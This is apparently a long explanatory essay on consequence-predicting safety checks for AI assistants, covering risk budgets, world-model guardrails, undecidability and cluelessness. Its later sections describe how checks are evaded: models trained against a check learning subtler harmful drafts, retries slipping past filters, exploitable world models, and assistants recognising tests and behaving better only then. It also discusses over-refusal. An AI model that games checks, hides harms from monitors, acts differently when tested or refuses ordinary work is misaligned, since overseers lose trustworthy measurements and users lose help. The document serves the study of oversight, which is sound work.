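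Small risks cause the opposite problem, because a limit that looks strict for one action can be loose for many. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.001 per cent. In the bandit experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 per cent, since 25 actions at that risk together have a 93 per cent chance of killing the agent.

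The expected number of harms is the same whether or not the risks are independent. If all 1,000 risks depended on the same mistaken belief, there might be a 0.1 per cent chance that every action caused harm and a 99.9 per cent chance that none did, but the expected number would still be one. A company should therefore decide how much total harm it can accept in a year and divide that among its answers, allowing more for those with large benefits.

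People often do not think this way about small risks. *Quantifying Harm* gives the example of a driver who has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal accident at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. Most drivers treat both risks as zero and prefer to arrive sooner. The paper therefore allows a measure of harm to give some small probabilities less weight, or more, as people do. That may be reasonable for one driver choosing for himself, but over 100 million trips the difference is about 50 deaths. A company whose AI system answers millions of people is in a similar position to someone setting the speed for every car.

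### Revising, asking or passing the case on

A check that can only refuse will refuse too many harmless requests. Wu and colleagues measured error rates in Qwen2.5-7B after training it to consider consequences. At those rates, a model given 1,000 requests with misleading wording, 50 of them harmful, would refuse about 42 of the harmful requests and about 505 of the 950 harmless ones. Everyday requests are easier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused. But they suggest that a false alarm rate of 2 per cent is optimistic for the cases where a check matters most.

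Revising is usually the best first response, because it can remove the harm from a draft while keeping what is useful. The draft about chest pain, for example, needs one more sentence saying when to call an ambulance. Revision works better when the check explains what would go wrong, as the tests of SafePred showed. It doesn't work when the harm is the purpose of the request. For example, no revised plan for secretly emptying a joint account would both satisfy the husband and protect his wife.

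Asking is better when one missing fact would change the verdict. "Is all of this money yours?" takes the man a few seconds to answer and may settle whether the assistant should help at all. Asking first is riskier when time matters, so if a user reports chest pain, the assistant should give the emergency advice first and ask about other symptoms afterwards. The man can also lie about the money, so a check that accepts every answer will stop only users who answer honestly.

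Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that a system seek human advice or refrain from acting when its sources conflict about what people's rights require. Human review suits serious cases that can wait, such as a large transfer of money. But the check in the table above would flag 218 answers in every 10,000. If the assistant gave 10 million answers a day and each review took five minutes, the company would need about 2,300 reviewers working eight hours a day. It could afford to review perhaps the most serious 1 per cent of flagged cases. Urgent cases, such as a woman with a tight chest, shouldn't wait for a reviewer at all.

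When the assistant refuses, it can still help the user. It might say that it can't judge her symptoms but that a tight chest can mean a heart attack, and tell her which number to call. If that raised the share of heart attacks treated in time from 50 to 80 per cent, it would prevent 60 of the 100 deaths that silence causes in the first table, three times as many as the blocked draft would have prevented.

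## Measuring the check's cost and reliability

The example of 10,000 requests assumed a check that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones. A company has to measure these rates for its own check, as well as what it costs to run and whether it makes anyone safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested each stage of such a check separately. Their results are less encouraging than those usually published by the designers of such checks.

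### Optional and enforced predictions

Zhao and colleagues compared three settings. With no prediction, an AI agent acts without consulting a world model. With optional prediction, it can query a world model about the outcome of a proposed action, but the result doesn't restrict what it does. With enforced prediction, each eligible action has to pass a gate, and so does any replacement for a blocked action.

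Four language models acted as the agent, and in the main tests each also served as its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a set of office workflows such as filing a compliance report. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent follows rules about which tools, files and information it may use. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, in which a simulated robot does jobs such as cleaning a fan. Confirmed safe success is the percentage of tasks that the robot completes and that pass the safety checks.

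| Acting model | Digital safety: unchecked → enforced | Digital completion: unchecked → enforced | Household safe success: unchecked → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

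The enforced check raised the digital safety score for all four models, but three of them completed less of their work. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini.

Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the world model in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 22.0 per cent with the option and 27.5 per cent without it, so predictions can't have caused that 5.5-point gap. GLM's fall of 7 points is only slightly larger and may also be chance, but Gemini's rise of nearly 13 points is harder to attribute to chance. The digital scores seem to vary less. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of unchecked runs, so gains of 6 to 10 points probably reflect a real effect.

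Optional prediction did little to improve safety. The digital safety score fell for two models and rose slightly for the other two. The agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 per cent of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found something similar when they offered nine models a simulator in games and robot tasks. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate, but average success fell for six of the nine models and rose by only a point or two for two others. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21 per cent of tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all and did 8 points worse. When Qian and colleagues told the agents to simulate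 every action first, average performance fell on every task.

The study used older models than Zhao and colleagues did and measured success, not safety, but its diagnosis still seems useful. Agents tended to settle on one plan and ask the simulator to confirm it, or to simulate repeatedly without making progress. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several plans and comparing the results. For the man with the savings, that would mean predicting what would happen if he invested everything, a small part or nothing, instead of asking whether the draft looks all right.

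### Why accuracy hides missed harms

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recordings of what agents had done. Each model received the situation and the proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a later one would break a safety rule. Models with high accuracy often missed many of the risky actions.

This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and compare two invented predictors.

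| | Never warns | Warns often |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |

A company that chose its world model by accuracy would pick the one that never warns.

Recall alone isn't enough either, since a predictor that flags everything has a recall of 100 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also report precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and a measure of whether the model identifies a rule that the action really breaks. Identifying the right rule matters when the agent has to revise its plan. If the world model flags the restaurant draft for a spelling mistake, fixing the mistake won't protect anyone's retirement.

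Models did worse when they had to predict further ahead. In the digital tasks, they made predictions for the current action and each of the next five. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the current action, even where accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged a later action directly, without predicting the steps in between.

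Part of the reason may be that errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole sequence of 20 steps right with a probability of

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

To get 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time, it would need an accuracy of about 99.5 per cent per step.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the check doesn't need every detail. The man loses his savings whether the restaurant closes in March or in June, so getting the month wrong doesn't matter. The calculation is too optimistic if a single mistaken belief, such as that the friend has no debts, distorts every step. A check can also skip the intermediate steps and judge the distant result directly, as SafePred does, but that doesn't make the result easier to foresee. The longest forecasts in these tests reached only five actions beyond the current one, while the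 restaurant may take two years to fail.

### Whether the predictions cause the improvement

A check may improve safety for reasons other than its predictions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the predictions before the gate and the agent used them. The results below are for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital tasks.

| What the check used | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
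| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted predictions, which labelled safe actions risky and risky ones safe, produced the highest safety score. If a task takes 20 actions and one is risky, an inverted check blocks the 19 harmless ones, so the agent probably never reaches the risky one. It breaks few rules because it does very little. Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 this way, but its task completion score was 4.7. An assistant that refused to discuss chest pain, savings or marriage would also do very well on a test that counted only harmful answers.

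In the test of irrelevant explanations, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace. They kept the world model's original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the safety score may have stayed high because the verdicts were still informative. The agent completed less, however, as one would expect if useful explanations help it find another way to finish.

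The best evidence about perfect short-term prediction comes from the trial runs, in which the check executed each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Compared with ordinary predictions, this made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased its completion. Better predictions can therefore help some agents, but even a correct report about one action doesn't prevent the agent from making a mistake later.

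The check failed in one household task, in which a robot had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check first blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. After trying and failing to switch it off, the robot proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave a risk of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the check allowed the action, even though the model's output still described the strip as live. The robot poured the water, and the task failed its safety evaluation.

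A low risk score can also lead an agent to stop checking for problems too early. In a digital task, an agent asked about a compliance report it had already drafted, received a risk score of zero and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator later recorded a breach of an access rule. By contrast, another agent with no world model worked out that it should turn off an electric fan before cleaning it.

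### The price of looking ahead

The enforced check used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used by an unchecked agent. In the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many as an unchecked agent. The extra tokens came from the predictions, the history and safety rules repeated for each prediction, and the agent's revised plans.

Whether that is expensive depends on how much harm the check prevents. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 1 cent and checking it raises the total to 6.3 cents, an extra 5.3 cents. If one answer in 500 would do harm and the check prevents 80 per cent of those harms, each prevented harm costs about $33. That is a very low price for preventing a heart attack but a high one for preventing a disappointing dinner. If the company checked only the tenth of its answers that concerned money, health or other people, and these accounted for 90 per cent of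 the harm, the cost per prevented harm would fall to about $3.70.

Simulating all the branches of a possible future costs far more. If every event could lead to five others, a check that followed them for six levels would have to make

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530 predictions

for a single draft. At 500 tokens each, that is nearly 10 million tokens. Following up only the three most likely events at each level reduces the total to 80 predictions, but it may discard an unlikely event that would have ruined someone.

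*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks actions without generating descriptions of the future. A small language model converts each step into numbers, and a simple network uses them to update a running summary of fixed size. For each proposed action, the check predicts the next summary and uses it to estimate the risk that this action causes harm and the risk that the steps so far are leading towards harm. The second estimate is meant to catch an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later makes the folder public.

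A prediction takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by running the check on safe tasks and recording the highest risk in each. For example, with 99 safe tasks and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these highest risks.

DreamGuard was trained on data from the SafetyDrift benchmark. In a held-out test on that benchmark, it caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe ones. All the false alarm rates on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7 per cent may be one false alarm in 27 safe runs, in which case the true rate could easily be above 10 per cent. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones.

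SafePred caught between 15 and 38 per cent of unsafe runs in these tests, far less than its own paper suggests. The comparison is weak evidence because a rival system's designers ran it, but it gives companies good reason to test any check on their own tasks. DreamGuard also can't suggest a safer action, and much of SafePred's benefit came from doing so. To screen restaurant advice, DreamGuard would need many examples of advice that later turned out badly.

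Ordinary software can enforce some protections with even less computation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts neural guardrails, in which a model judges whether an action is safe, with symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules. A rule can guarantee that a specific requirement is met, which a model can't do because its judgement can always fail. Such rules can't recognise bad advice about a marriage, but they can protect the wife's half of the savings. A bank could require both owners to approve any large transfer from a joint account, which would prevent a secret transfer whatever the world model predicted.

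### Programs that no check can judge

Faster computers and better world models would ease many of these problems, but some limits would remain. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian et al., 2016) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer it. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. If we had a perfect test for harm, we could use it on the new program to find out whether T stops, so no such test can exist.

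Some programs are hard to judge because what they do depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or disproved it in more than 250 years. A program could search for an exception and empty the man's bank account if it finds one. A check would have to settle the conjecture to establish for certain whether his money is safe.

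A check can spend a minute trying to prove that a program is safe and refuse the program if it hasn't succeeded by then, so it doesn't have to judge every program. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, warned in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that nobody would know whether the checking algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped. A time limit removes that uncertainty. As long as the proofs are sound, the check never passes a harmful program.

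A check that never approves a harmful program also refuses some harmless ones, and giving it more time can't eliminate this entirely. If a set of rules could eventually certify every safe program and never certified an unsafe one, someone could decide whether any program is safe by simulating it while searching for its certificate. Either the simulated harm or the certificate would eventually appear. The proof rules out any procedure that decides every case, so no such set of rules exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) takes its title from a theorem of this kind about gatekeepers for AI agents.

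How much this matters depends on which programs people need to run. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove some restricted kinds of program safe, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with a superintelligence, which would have to run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) instead recommends building AI systems that always halt, so that a test for alignment is at least possible in principle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a similar argument seems to apply to all programs. People run billions of programs every day without a proof of safety.

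The theorem mostly doesn't apply to the advice assistant, because a reply about chest pain is a few paragraphs of text, which a check can always finish processing. But the check has no information about the woman's heart. The theorem becomes relevant when the assistant's output is a program or a new agent. Refusing whatever the check hasn't cleared is sensible in those cases and for large bank transfers, but it would be the wrong rule for someone who may need an ambulance.

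### Consequences that take too long to calculate

Many questions that a computer could answer in principle would take it far too long in practice. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains this with a salad bar. Judging 30 ingredients separately takes 30 tastings. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious but taste awful together, so to be sure of the best salad you have to consider every combination. There are more than a billion combinations (2^30 − 1), which would take about 34 years at one per second.

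Pieces of advice also have to be judged in combination. Telling the man to ask for the restaurant's accounts may be useful, and so may telling him to keep the plan from his friend's creditors, but the two together could involve him in a fraud. Thirty possible pieces of advice again allow more than a billion possible answers. Stenseke finds similar difficulties in working out causes and in acting with partial information, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

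That conclusion concerns machines that always find the best action. A consequence check only needs to judge one draft, which is easier, and an approximate answer can be enough. Suppose the outcome depends on 20 uncertain facts, each either true or false. There are then about a million possible situations, but the check can simulate a random sample of 1,000, drawn according to their probability. That is enough to estimate the probability of harm to within about 3 percentage points, if the world model is right about each situation.

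Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. If an answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing the user, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 simulations will include a death. The check would need about 3,000 simulations to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one death. It can do better by deliberately simulating dangerous possibilities, such as the tight chest being a heart attack, and weighting each one by its probability, but someone has to think of those possibilities first.

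### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman raised a deeper doubt about judging actions by their results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* presents his argument that many actions affect which people will exist, and that those people's lives have enormous further effects nobody can predict. If the restaurant opens, two customers might meet there and have a child, whose descendants could include a great doctor or a tyrant. The foreseeable consequences, such as the lost savings, are "a drop in the ocean". If the total effect is what matters, the check seems to give no indication of whether its advice does good or harm.

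A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, since nobody has more reason to expect a tyrant if the restaurant opens than if it doesn't. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts this reply for what she calls simple cluelessness, where there is no particular reason to expect the hidden effects to favour either choice. They may be huge, but they add nothing to the expected difference between the choices, so the man's savings can still decide the matter. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) more cautiously argues that nobody can independently justify treating unforeseeable effects as cancelling out, but that all practical reasoning would be impossible otherwise.

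Derek Shiller argues, in an abstract on PhilArchive, that if chance events are everywhere, the effects of our acts probably disappear soon. Who meets whom in twenty years would then depend on chance, with or without the restaurant.

Greaves thinks a harder problem arises when there are specific reasons to expect hidden effects in both directions. Encouraging millions of people to ask an assistant about their marriages might help some of them leave cruel partners, but it might also weaken the habit of confiding in friends or change what people expect of a marriage. These effects are systematic, so a company can't assume they cancel out, and it has little evidence for weighing them against each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, so even in simple cases it may be less safe than she believes to assume that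 hidden effects cancel out.

Whoever is right, a check on single answers can reasonably ignore effects that there is no reason to expect. The check is still useful, just as a doctor's treatment is useful even though she knows nothing about her patient's great-grandchildren. But predictions about one person won't show the effects of giving similar advice to millions. The company has to look for those effects by surveying both users and non-users of the assistant over several years.

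### What to measure before relying on a check

The most important figure is recall for serious harms, and measuring it requires drafts already known to have had bad results. The company could collect these from complaints, follow-up surveys and expert reviews, leaving out cases that may have been in the world model's training data. If the check catches all of 29 randomly chosen harmful drafts, the company can be 95 per cent confident that recall is above 90 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that recall is above 99 per cent takes 299 drafts without a miss. The company should measure recall separately for immediate and delayed harms, since a check that detects dangerous medical advice may still miss loneliness that takes a year to develop.

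An evaluation of the check should measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary requests, and should follow up with some of the people whose answers it blocked. A safety score means little unless it is reported alongside how many people got the help they needed, as the inverted predictions showed.

The company can test whether the predictions are useful by comparing the check with a gate that blocks the same share of drafts at random. If both prevent about the same number of harms, the world model adds nothing. The company should also count how often a warning leads to a safer answer, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often reacted to a prediction without becoming safer.

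The company should record the cost and delay for each completed request, including revisions, and compare the check with other ways to spend the same money. The check costs more than six times as much as an unchecked answer, so it has to do better than asking the assistant for several drafts and having a panel of experts review the riskiest ones.

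## How the check can be gamed

Suppose the check catches 95 per cent of the harmful drafts in the company's tests. That figure applies to the drafts the assistant wrote at the time. If the company then trains the assistant on drafts that passed, the assistant will write different ones, and the check becomes a second proxy. The invented figures below cover two kinds of harmful draft about the restaurant. Blunt drafts tell the man to invest everything, and subtle ones mention a risk and then talk him out of worrying about it.

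| Kind of harmful draft | Share before training | Share the check catches | Share after training on drafts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| Subtle | 5% | 20% | 81% |

The check's recall falls from 95 to 35 per cent, although nobody has changed it. Harmful drafts also become rarer at first, because most of them failed the check. But if users' ratings still reward encouragement, further training will tend to bring them back in the subtle form. Something similar happened in the booking experiment described earlier, where a model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them.

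This is another reason to keep the final check out of training. The company should also measure recall again after every update, using harmful drafts from the new version.

### Selection through retries

A system can get past a check without any training if it can keep trying. If a harmful draft passes 5 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one of 20 drafts gets through. The tries may come from a user who keeps asking for another answer, or from the check's own revision step. Retries matter less when drafts for the same request tend to pass or fail together. If every draft passes for 5 per cent of harmful requests and none passes for the rest, 20 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

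In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on five small models trained to be safe. They used 313 harmful requests without adversarial wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate of harmful responses with single answers, and reached 64 per cent with 10,000 samples.

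These models had no separate check, and another language model judged the answers. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated answers. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of perfectly safe requests. Part of the rise may therefore be the judge's error, but the warning about testing each request only once still holds. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) similarly found that estimated failure rates start near zero and settle only after a moderate number of repeats. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that the total risk can also be high when no single request is especially risky.

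Angell and colleagues also offer a way to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If the copy writes an answer once in 100 samples and the original once in 10,000, the answer counts for a hundredth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of including such an answer. A company could use this to estimate how often harmful drafts pass its check. It would have to test many phrasings, since ordinary rewording changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

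The simplest defence is to limit retries. Three tries, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, give a 14 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, instead of 64. A blocked draft is also evidence that the request may be harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, about 8 per cent of blocked drafts were harmful. If the assistant wrote a second draft for each of those requests, 80 per cent of the second drafts that were also blocked would be harmful, assuming the check's errors are independent. They often won't be, because whatever caused an error on the first draft may cause one on the second. Stopping after two blocks still seems sensible, provided that the woman with chest pain then gets a standard emergency message.

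The check's explanations create a similar trade-off. SafePred's warnings helped an agent find safer ways to finish its tasks, but a system under pressure to pass the check could use its explanations to find wording that hides the problem. The company can use the explanations to guide revisions while keeping them out of the training data.

### Exploitable world models

Choosing the draft that looks safest also favours drafts whose risk the world model underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Random errors are enough to cause this. If ten drafts each carry a 10 per cent risk of harm, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest prediction will average about 5.4 per cent, so the chosen draft will look about half as risky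 as it is.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a world model can be accurate enough to rule out such mistakes. It calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_model(π) > J_model(π′), while J_true(π′) > J_true(π)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, either in the world model or in reality. The definition concerns the ranking of policies, not the size of the errors. Suppose the man gains 1 if the restaurant survives and loses 1 if it fails. A world model that puts the chance of survival at 90 per cent when it is really 60 is badly wrong, but it still correctly ranks investing above not investing. A model that puts the chance at 51 per cent when it is really 49 gets the ranking wrong, even though it is off by only two percentage points.

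The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when a system can continuously vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range. The only exceptions are when the available policies have exactly the same ranking in the world model as in reality, or when they are all equally good in one of the two. The proof considers small changes to a policy. Unless exactly the same changes improve it in the model and in reality, some change improves it in one and makes it worse in the other. Restricting the system to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action, doesn't remove the problem.

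This resembles the earlier result on hackable rewards, but the two differ when a company chooses among a finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists under that condition, apart from a degenerate case that the newer paper identifies. The same conditions do not guarantee an unexploitable world model, and it is an open question which conditions would. World models are harder to analyze because changing the probability of one event also changes how often everything after it happens, whereas expected reward is a linear function of the rewards.

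A weaker guarantee is possible. The paper calls a world model ε-exploitable if the model and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. No disagreement larger than ε can then occur if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, is at most

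H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

| Largest error per step (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps | 203 steps |

A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires errors about a hundred times smaller.

If the restaurant takes two years to fail and the world model predicts one day at a time, the horizon is 730 steps. To rule out disagreements larger than a tenth of the maximum total reward, the error per day would have to be at most about 0.015 per cent. With monthly steps, the limit is about 0.48 per cent, which is nearly the same as 30 days of errors at the daily limit. Longer steps therefore help only if the model can predict a month more accurately than it could by chaining 30 daily predictions.

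These results don't show that any particular check is easy to game. The main theorem proves that some wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but the difference between them may be too small to matter, and training may never find the pair. The theorem applies equally to a terrible world model and to one with errors of one in a billion. The safe horizon is a worst-case bound, so a particular model may remain reliable for much longer. The proofs also cover only worlds with finitely many situations and actions. A gate doesn't have to rank every policy correctly to limit risk. If it blocks every policy with a predicted risk above 1 per cent, and its predictions are never wrong by more than 1 percentage point, no policy with a true risk above 2 per cent gets through.

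### Independent predictors and observed errors

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each check passes 5 per cent of harmful drafts and their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent pass both, and the chance that at least one of 20 harmful drafts gets through is about 5 per cent. But if 80 per cent of the drafts that fool the first check also fool the second, 4 per cent pass both, and that chance rises to about 56 per cent. Two copies of one language model, or two models trained on similar text, may be closer to the second case. The company should measure the overlap on known harmful drafts. A second check also adds false alarms.

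Agreement between predictors can be misleading. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs on an ordinary surface, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. A group of predictors continued to agree there, although they were all wrong. A safety filter that relied on their disagreement let the car crash, and so did one that looked for inconsistencies within the world model's own estimates.

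Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the car's camera shows next. It acts on the most dangerous situation within a range around the next prediction. The range tends to widen when an error falls outside it and can shrink when errors stay inside. If the target miss rate is 10 per cent, one miss shifts the setting as far as nine hits shift it back. The range has a maximum size so that one bad prediction doesn't make the filter far too cautious. In the slippery area, the filter detected the growing errors and steered the car away. Cao and Bansal report fewer failures than with earlier filters, in simulation and on real robots, with no drop in completed tasks.

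This is good evidence for auditing predictions against real outcomes, but the car gets feedback almost immediately, while the company has to wait two years to learn what happened to the restaurant. The company can check some predictions sooner, such as whether the man would invest within a month or tell his wife. If those turn out badly wrong, it should lower the risk limit for similar advice right away.

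### Slow harms, false descriptions and recognised tests

If the company trains the assistant against a check that covers only the next month, training may favour advice whose harms appear later. A longer horizon only partly fixes this, because predictions further ahead are less reliable, so the company also needs follow-up surveys.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable risk. They measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose each evening's conversation raises the log-odds that the lonely user loses touch with her friends by 0.01. If the increases add up, a year of conversations would raise a 1 per cent probability to 28 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a shared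 risk budget, similar to the yearly limit on total harm described earlier, but leave its design to future work. One budget should cover all of a user's conversations, since a separate budget for each conversation would reset every evening.

A user can mislead the check by describing the situation falsely, much as annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the man says that all the savings are his, Bengio and colleagues would record this as a claim he made, not as a fact about the money. Suppose 70 per cent of the men who ask such a question own all the money and say so, and two-thirds of the others falsely say the same. The claim then raises the probability that he owns it all from 70 to 78 per cent, so the check should still account for the wife. Bengio and colleagues expect that separating claims from facts will also give some protection against planted instructions, but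 their proof doesn't cover hostile users. For a large transfer, a bank's requirement that both owners approve is better protection because it doesn't depend on the man's honesty.

Bengio and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Suppose an assistant writes harmful drafts in 5 per cent of difficult cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the company will measure a harm rate of 1 per cent. More tests of the same kind will only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. The company should also review a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and treat a large gap between the harm rates in tests and in real conversations as a reason to distrust the tests.

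### Predictions that change what they predict

Auditing against real outcomes is also difficult because a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this performative prediction. If the assistant warns the woman that she may be having a heart attack, and she goes to hospital and survives, the warning can look like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that preventing the predicted condition may be the whole purpose of a medical prediction. But if a company retrained its check on these outcomes, the check might then predict that women with her symptoms rarely die.

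Blocked drafts cause a related problem, since nobody sees what would have happened if the assistant had sent them. When the possible harm is minor, the company could send a small random share of blocked drafts and track the results. It would be wrong to do this with dangerous medical advice, so the company has to rely on expert review and past cases instead.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence made economic forecasting impossible. Later scholars showed that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose publishing a probability q that the restaurant will fail makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.6q, because nervous suppliers ask for payment in advance. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

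Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. Suppose lenders keep supporting the restaurant if the published probability of failure is below 50 per cent, and withdraw otherwise. The restaurant has a 30 per cent chance of failing if they stay and a 95 per cent chance if they withdraw. Forecasts of 30 and 95 per cent would both be accurate, but publishing the higher one makes the restaurant much more likely to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, and adds that such predictions are not always desirable.

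The danger increases if the company releases a predictor's forecasts and then rewards it for their accuracy. The average squared error is 0.21 for the 30 per cent forecast and about 0.05 for the 95 per cent one. Training would therefore favour the forecast that closes the restaurant, because failure is then easier to predict.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In developing the Scientist AI plan described earlier, Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive. They train their predictor on a fixed dataset to match the probabilities that follow from that data and a set of initial assumptions. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens when people use its predictions. They can add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as evidence to explain.

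The predictor treats the release of a forecast as an action and predicts its effects. A separate program then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = predicted probability of the event, if the system releases q

If several forecasts fit, the program chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the restaurant example, it would release the 30 per cent forecast. If none fits exactly, it can release one that comes close.

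The guardrail measures harm by comparing releasing an output with withholding it:

added harm = max(0, log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld)

The check withholds the output if the added harm, measured in log-odds, reaches a threshold. On this scale, raising a risk from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.70, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04. The measure assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis, and a question about chest pain is clearly such a case.

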